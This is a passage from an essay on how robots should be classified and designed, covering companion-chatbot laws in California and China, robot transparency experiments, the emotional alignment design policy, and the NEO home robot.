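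The proposal's main weakness is that it says too little about present robots. If the minimum we owe them is nothing, context decides everything, and a manipulative provider has a lot of influence over the context. So we need another minimum, owed to the people around the robot, which for now matters much more than anything we might owe the robot itself. Whatever the robot's role, these people shouldn't be exposed to avoidable danger, secretly recorded or lied to about what it feels. The maths tutor in Earp and colleagues' example may refuse to discuss loneliness, but it should still direct a suicidal student to help.

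### The case for a single class

Bryson would rather put all robots in one public class, as machines that somebody owns and is responsible for. A single class is easy to teach, and juries and nurses don't have to interpret relationships. She could add that people won't keep a robot's status separate from its role. People attribute more feeling to robots with a social function than to those with an economic one, so a hospital that officially calls its robot a companion may suggest to patients that it has feelings.

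This is a good argument for having one public account of what present robots are, but a nurse can't use that account to decide whether to take the robot away while the old man is asleep. We can tell the public that every robot on sale is a machine with an owner and still allow robots different roles. Bryson's worry suggests that hospitals should be careful with the word "companion", because people could mistake a description of the robot's role for a claim about its status.

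A more practical problem is that a robot's role can change over time. The daughter might buy a machine to remind her mother to take her tablets and find two years later that her mother tells it things she tells nobody else. Nobody decided to make it a confidante, and the promises that came with a reminder service may not cover that role. The provider could adjust its duties to the actual relationship, but it would have to monitor the mother more closely to find out how attached she is. It seems better to base the duties on what the robot can do, because a provider that sells a robot with a lasting memory and an affectionate voice can expect some users to grow attached to it.

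Companies can also choose whichever label suits them, or use two at once, for example by advertising a robot as a companion but calling it a product in the contract. This would be easy to get away with if classification depended only on the maker's stated purpose. Legislators in California and China have recently had to deal with this problem.

### California's companion laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a "companion chatbot" as an AI system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which includes having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what a system can do, so a company can't avoid it simply by calling its product an assistant. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that, unless an exemption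 applies, a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether the law covers it, and expects more chatbots to meet the definition as they improve.

The exemptions bring use back in. They cover:

- bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, business operations or technical assistance
- video game characters that can talk only about the game, and not about subjects such as mental health
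- stand-alone voice assistants, as long as they don't sustain a relationship or say things likely to provoke an emotional response

An analysis for the California Legislature reports that the bill lost some supporters after amendments that included the exemptions for smart speakers and video games. The boundaries are also uncertain. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* gives the example of a customer service bot that repeatedly deals with the same person, which might or might not count as a sustained relationship.

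SB 243 doesn't mention robots, but nothing in its definition of a companion chatbot excludes a machine with a body. The widow's robot would probably count as one at home, since it talks with her and remembers her. On the ward, the exemption for business operations might apply if the hospital used the robot only to deliver supplies. That condition would no longer hold once patients began to chat with it. So the law could put the same robot in two classes, depending on how people used it.

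The law's main disclosure requirement would do little for the widow. The operator, the person or company that makes the chatbot available, must disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable user would otherwise think it was. Nobody is likely to mistake a robot on wheels for a human. The widow is more likely to believe that the machine cares about her, and the disclosure doesn't address that. The operator's duty to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts would help her more. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

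In September 2026 California extended the definition to certain physical products. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws* (2026), the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 867* (2026) bans until 1 January 2031 the manufacture and sale of toys that contain companion chatbots. National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety* (2026) explains that a toy is a physical product designed, marketed *or* manufactured for play by children under 16. Parental controls and time limits do not exempt a toy. To sell it, the company has to remove the functions that make it a companion.

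A company could still sell a talking robot bear for older people, but not the same bear for children's play, so intended use and vulnerability both matter. The "or" in the definition makes it harder for a company to avoid the rule by printing "for adults" on the box, because a bear designed for children remains a toy however a shop advertises it. But some products will be hard to classify. Jing Daily's *AI toys are teaching Chinese Gen Alpha friendship* describes a blurred line between adult collectibles and children's toys in the Chinese market.

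National Law Review also points out that many companies may be involved in making and running one toy. One makes the body, another supplies the AI model, and another connects the two. The brand may choose the personality, while a hosting company installs later updates. So even if a law classes a toy correctly, parents may not know which company to complain to.

A second new law makes the user's age matter for software too. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) reports that operators will have to find out users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. For children under 16, they must switch off the chatbot's lasting memory by default, which removes much of what makes it a companion. SB 243 has no special protection for older people, so a user with dementia gets the same protections as any other adult.

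### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, focus on the relationship between the user and the AI. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules cover AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to provide "ongoing emotional interaction". Customer service, work assistants and educational services are exempt unless they involve such interaction. The Han Kun lawyers distinguish services by duration, and read the rules as covering long-term emotional company but not a single chat with a customer service bot.

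Providers must not make users emotionally dependent or aim to replace their contact with other people. They may not offer children virtual partners or relatives. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, shows that the government wants providers to expand into companionship for older people. But providers must guide older users in healthy use, display the risks prominently and respond promptly to requests for help.

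Old age is a crude measure of vulnerability, since many people of 82 understand what a chatbot is. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, recommend taking a user's mental condition into account as well. That would suit the widow better, because she could enjoy her robot without special warnings while she is well and get more protection if she develops dementia. But someone would have to assess her, and she might reasonably object to the provider doing it.

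The rules never mention robots. The December 2025 draft, as quoted by 贾 and 龙 (2026) in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, covered "products or services", while the final text covers only services. A robot's conversation is still a service, and nothing in the final text exempts it because it comes from a robot, although the change might suggest that the government meant to leave out hardware. 段 and colleagues assume that several sets of rules can apply to one product. Their example is a lifelike companion robot for older people that has emotional conversations, presents itself as a character and moves around a room. They add that liability is still legally unsettled when a robot causes harm through a decision of its own.

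If the rules do cover the widow's robot, they would help her most when it is resold. Providers must let users copy and delete their past conversations, so she could save hers before her daughter wiped the machine. But if the daughter had registered the account in her own name, the provider might treat the daughter as the user, and the widow would have to ask her for a copy.

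## Designing robots to fit their class

California defines a companion chatbot by its human-like features and its ability to sustain a relationship, and companies choose whether to build these in. A robot's class is therefore partly a design decision. The provider of the widow's robot could have put the same motors and software into a grey trolley that beeps, or into a soft figure called Rosie that asks her how she slept. Researchers disagree about what should guide that choice. Some want designers to make the robot's workings visible, others want its appearance to match its moral status, and a third group would stop designing tools, servants and companions altogether.

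### How a design suggests a class

*An Empirical Design Justice Approach to Identifying Ethical Considerations* (Markelius, 2024) lists common ways of making an artificial agent seem like a person: giving it a name, a gender, a voice, an invented life story, and gestures or other non-verbal cues. People are more likely to form deep relationships with such agents than with a plain chat window, and may suffer more if the company changes or ends the service. A body adds to the effect. Markelius cites a review in which nearly all the studies found that a robot's physical presence affected how people perceived it, interacted with it or performed a task.

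Ladak and colleagues describe an experiment in which people felt closer to a robot that responded emotionally than to one that stayed neutral, and found the emotional robot more likeable and human-like. But they also cite evidence that apparent emotion can make a machine seem creepy, so makers can't assume that more of it is better.

A robot that remembers and mentions what its owner said last week seems like a particular individual. Marketing can shape how people see a robot before they meet it, because they attribute more feeling to a robot with a social purpose.

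The wrong impression also causes practical problems. *Why robots should be technical* (2020) points out that people predict unfamiliar things from what they already know. If a robot's design leads them to think it works like a person, they will use what they know about people to explain its mistakes. Suppose the widow tells her robot that she feels faint and it answers with the weather forecast. She may decide that it is heartless or offended, when in fact its microphone missed half the sentence and she only needs to repeat it.

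### Show the machine

Bryson thought builders should give owners access to a robot's program, and the fourth EPSRC principle is that a robot's machine nature should be transparent. *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection* makes transparency something engineers can build by defining it as a mechanism that exposes a robot's decision making.

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested such a mechanism on R5, a small tracked robot that roamed a pen looking for people. R5 had six "drives", or possible goals, each with its own priority. They included avoiding obstacles, protecting its motors and "sleeping" to save its battery. A display showed the drives and highlighted the active ones.

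In one experiment, 45 people watched a video of the robot online, about half of them with the display. In the other, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot in person, and the researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others. Everyone then described what the robot was doing and why. A researcher scored the answers for accuracy without knowing which group each person was in.

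| | Video only | Video and display | Robot only | Robot and display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the description (0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display raised accuracy by more than 80% in both experiments. But it didn't make people less inclined to attribute a mind to the robot. Online, people who saw the display were more likely to say that the robot was thinking, though this result was only borderline statistically significant (p = 0.050). In person the difference was smaller and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.50). Ratings of intelligence hardly changed in either experiment.

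Wortham and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that people think getting around a room is easy, so participants were surprised by how many steps it took. That is plausible, but "thinking" is also vague. Someone could say that R5 thinks as a chess program does, without supposing that it feels anything. The researchers didn't ask whether R5 had feelings or whether anyone could wrong it, so the experiments don't show whether transparency reduces moral concern.

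In person, 12 of the 27 people who saw the display said they themselves felt happy, compared with 5 of the 28 who didn't see it. The overall difference in reported emotion wasn't quite statistically significant, but it doesn't support the hope that seeing how a robot works makes people feel more distant from it.

A screen isn't always practical, so Wortham and Rogers (2017), in *The Muttering Robot*, had a robot announce its decisions aloud. This improved understanding about as much as the display had, though users might tire of hearing the announcements. Wortham's thesis, *Using other minds*, reports that showing or speaking a robot's internal state also helped in a larger and more international sample.

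More recent research has applied the idea to household chores. In *SHRIMP* (2026), participants asked a robot to do jobs such as setting the table and preparing a snack. They rated it more transparent when they could see and edit its step-by-step plan than when they couldn't see the plan (p = 0.026). One participant used the steps to work out how to word the next instruction. Participants rated transparency themselves, so the result doesn't measure what they understood, and being able to edit the plan may have influenced the ratings.

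A display like this could usefully show the widow that her robot came into the bedroom because a reminder was due, not because it was worried about her. But R5's six drives came from a plan engineers wrote, and a neural network contains nothing as easy to read. A display of why the robot asked about her late husband would have to be simplified, and the provider would decide what to leave out.

### Match appearance to status

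The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) propose in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* that designers should make artificial entities so that people's emotional reactions to them suit the entities' capacities and moral status. A design can break this rule by making people feel too much or too little concern for the entity.

They call too much concern *overshooting*. It happens when a cute face and a pleading voice lead people to make sacrifices for a machine that is little more than a tool. In their example, a parent buys luxury features for a chatbot companion with money that should have paid for a child's emergency dental care.

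Too little concern for a system is called *undershooting*. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine that a company has put a system with the full mental life of a human adult in a bland box. The system longs to live, but it can display only "Deleting the program will cancel all ongoing tasks. Continue? Y/N". Even users who know that the box contains a person might press Y to save themselves some trouble.

A robot's design can also lead people to feel the right amount of concern for it but the wrong kind. For example, a company might build assistants that want evenings and weekends off, then train them to seem delighted to work nonstop. If anyone ever makes one of Petersen's willing servants, this rule would require it to enjoy doing laundry as much as it appears to.

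Under the policy, accurate information isn't enough. If a robot has an expressive face and a label on its chest saying it isn't sentient, its owner may believe the label and still feel that the robot is sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sebo consider this design flawed in at least one respect, though not necessarily wrong overall. They make an exception for fiction and role-play, so it's fine to mourn an AI companion as we mourn a character in a film, as long as our ordinary attitudes return the next day.

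*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that designers can follow the policy only if they can assess a system's moral standing with reasonable confidence. Schwitzgebel and Sebo's answer is to make the design reflect the doubt, for instance by giving more features such as faces and voices to systems that are more likely to have moral standing. A system that probably has goals but probably can't feel should come across as having goals but not feelings.

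This is a sensible answer, but somebody still has to estimate the probabilities, and companies that sell companions would benefit from a high estimate. Schwitzgebel's other proposal, the *design policy of the excluded middle*, is to avoid, where possible, building systems whose status is radically unclear. If companies followed this policy, the designer's job would be easier.

The policy fairly clearly advises against making present service robots plead, whimper or claim to be lonely, since we have no good reason to think that these robots feel anything. If makers know that people tend to read too much into a talking robot, Schwitzgebel and Sebo would let them compensate by giving it fewer signs of feeling. It is harder to justify making people feel less for a system than it deserves on the grounds that their feelings might be dangerous, since that is arguably a kind of deception.

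The policy would be more awkward for robots that could suffer. People were less angry about the abuse of a spider-like robot than of upright ones, so a spider-like robot with feelings might need a face to be treated properly. Schwitzgebel and Sebo compare this to asking left-handed people to pretend to be right-handed. They accept such disguises to reduce harm in the short term, but would rather people got over the prejudice in the long run.

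They don't think the law should enforce the policy strictly. States might let adults buy emotionally misleading products with clear labels while banning their sale to children. California's ban on toys that contain companion chatbots is close to this restriction on sales to children.

### Leave the classes behind

Both of these rules accept that a robot may be a tool. In *Beyond the Command*, Wagman and Parks (2021) argue that designers shouldn't start from any of the familiar classes. They write from feminist science and technology studies, which examines how technology reflects and shapes power relations, including those between men and women.

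They begin with the command "Alexa, tell me the weather!" Amazon gave its assistant a feminine voice and clerical work of the kind that women have usually done. They add that Amazon designed it to comply with any human request, even an aggressive one. So millions of people practise giving orders to something that sounds like a female secretary. Wagman and Parks then criticise four ways of thinking about robots:

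- As a **tool**, a robot is something to control, and people can excuse shouting at Alexa because it is "just a tool". This also hides the people whose labour goes into it.
- As a **human companion**, it reproduces its designers' picture of an ideal human. Robots with fat, dark-skinned or transgender bodies are rare.
- As an **animal**, it repeats the human habit of breeding and controlling other species. They mention children who saw a live tortoise in a museum and thought a robot one would be more convenient.
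- As a **slave**, it makes the relationship between master and slave look like an acceptable one to build and sell.

The point about gender is the strongest, because it doesn't require Alexa to have feelings. It concerns the people the machine resembles, as does the objection to the man who beats his black robot butler. Nobody has shown that ordering Alexa about makes users treat women worse, but a company can easily avoid the risk by not choosing a feminine voice for a machine that takes orders. The objection to tools is weaker. Controlling a mindless robot completely does it no injustice, and Wagman and Parks themselves don't want to abolish tools.

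In place of the four models, Wagman and Parks propose the *social machine*, an object designed to take part in social relations with people, with careful attention to agency, equitability, inclusion and mutuality. "Agency" means less here than it does in moral philosophy, because they borrow the term from the sociologist Bruno Latour, for whom a kettle acts when it boils water. "Equitability" means that neither side inevitably dominates. Wagman and Parks regret that other researchers stop short of accepting that a robot might have valid needs, though a mindless robot has none.

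Wagman and Parks say that a robot is a social machine because of how its designers thought about inequality and tried to remedy it, not because of any physical feature. Two robots could therefore look and behave alike to a buyer even though only one is a social machine.

The examples from art are more helpful. Kelly Dobson reprogrammed a blender, Blendie, to respond when someone imitates its noise. It spins slowly if you growl at a low pitch and faster if you growl at a higher one. Stephanie Dinkins has regularly talked about racism and emotions with Bina48, a humanoid robot in the form of a black woman, and takes its answers seriously even though some are nonsense.

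Judging from these, a domestic version would probably hum or click instead of speaking in a woman's voice, and look like neither a person nor a pet. Its owner would have to learn some of its ways, and its maker would take care over where the parts came from and how to dispose of them. Some buyers would like that. But growling at a blender is fun partly because nothing depends on it, and the widow needs a robot that understands her the first time she asks for her tablets.

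### One robot among many copies

None of these rules determines whether a robot should seem like an individual. Arnold and Scheutz, in *HRI ethics and type-token ambiguity*, approach this question through the philosophical distinction between a type and a token. If "the" appears twice on a page, the page contains one word type and two tokens of it. Likewise, the widow's robot is both a model that the provider makes in quantity and the particular machine that fetches her glasses.

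A care robot works better if it becomes an individual to its user. It can learn how she likes to be helped out of the bath and remember what she has told it. But the more it does this, the harder it is to replace when it wears out. Arnold and Scheutz mention owners of damaged Roombas who wanted their own robot back rather than an identical working one.

The user may also wrongly assume that a robot with a distinct body keeps separate records. Suppose a care home resident tells a robot with a dented arm things she wouldn't tell the others. If the robots share their records over a network, every robot in the building has access to what she said.

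Advice raises a similar problem. If a robot suggests a walk and the resident asks why, she may want to know whether it is considering her or repeating what every robot of that model says. Arnold and Scheutz think the robot should be able to explain what its makers designed it to conclude, and from what information, without overwhelming her with technical detail.

They recommend that designers present the robot as a channel rather than a self-contained individual. It probably shouldn't describe damage to its body in the first person, because "my arm hurts" invites sympathy when no one there is suffering. Designers should prepare users for the robot's replacement, transfer important history to the new machine, and perhaps warn people that losing the old one may upset them more than they expect.

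This is good advice, but it involves the same loss of privacy as the backups Bryson recommended. The widow could avoid most of that by keeping the copy herself, on a memory card in a drawer, but if she lost the card, the new robot would have to start again.

### NEO as housekeeper and companion

The robotics company 1X launched NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, in October 2025. It is 5 feet 6 inches tall and weighs 66 pounds. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the launch statement, gives the price as $20,000 for early buyers, with a $499 monthly subscription to follow. According to the statement, NEO becomes "a personal housekeeper" at the press of a button or "a simple verbal command".

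1X's product page, *NEO Home Robot*, markets the same robot for both utility and companionship. Under "Utility", NEO does chores. Under "Companion", it tells jokes and stories, plays games, and uses its memory to personalise conversations. Further down the page, 1X uses "Companion" as the name of the voice interface, which lets owners use all the robot's features without a phone. The companionship on offer may therefore be mainly a conversational form of voice control.

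NEO does show some of its workings through rings of light where its ears would be, which indicate its battery level and whether it is paying attention, among other things. These signals are useful, but 1X calls them "Emotive Ear Rings", which presents even battery level as an emotion. The page also describes an app for scheduling chores and monitoring the robot, but doesn't mention a display of its decisions like R5's.

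When NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely. According to smartmania.cz's Czech report *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the employee sees the home through the robot's cameras and steers it with a virtual-reality headset, and NEO's lights change colour throughout the session. In an early press trial, a human operator controlled every movement, and NEO still took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge. Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, wants NEO to become fully autonomous but says remote control will never disappear, according to Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*.

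While someone is steering NEO, a person is doing the housework, and the owner owes that person courtesy for their own sake. The artist Lauren Lee McCarthy, whose work Wagman and Parks discuss, explored this situation by using cameras and smart devices to act as people's home assistant for up to a week. Neither she nor the participants fully understood their relationship. NEO's lights at least show the owner when someone is steering it, although a user with dementia might not remember what the colour means.

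Under Schwitzgebel and Sebo's policy, NEO could elicit too much concern or too little. TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today* describes it as "gentle-faced (though mouthless)" and covered in soft fabric. 1X says the soft body is a safety measure, and the missing mouth makes NEO less human. But its jokes and memory could still draw more affection than a machine without feelings warrants. During a remote session, the owner may instead show too little concern for the worker operating it. Wagman and Parks would also object to a housekeeper who appears on command, and they already worry about digital workers whose labour companies treat as mechanical.

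NEO is also hard to identify as an individual. Each remote session also helps train the AI model that NEO runs on, so what it learns in the widow's kitchen could change how the robot behaves in someone else's. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a NEO head with no body that could sit on a mantelpiece and control the home. If the head and the humanoid shared a voice and a memory, the widow might struggle to say which of them she was fond of.

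Paro, the robot seal, is a narrower and mostly more straightforward product. It does no chores, and because it doesn't talk, it can't promise to be there for anyone. Its cooing invites more concern than a mindless machine needs, which breaks the emotional alignment policy unless its user treats the concern as a kind of play. But a screen listing Paro's active drives would probably spoil the comfort it gives, so it seems better to let patients enjoy the seal and make sure that those who can understand know it is a machine.

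Ambiguity is harder to justify in a housekeeping robot, because it can fold laundry just as well without seeming to have moods. 1X could reduce the confusion by calling the ear rings "status lights" and the companion feature "voice control", without changing the machine.
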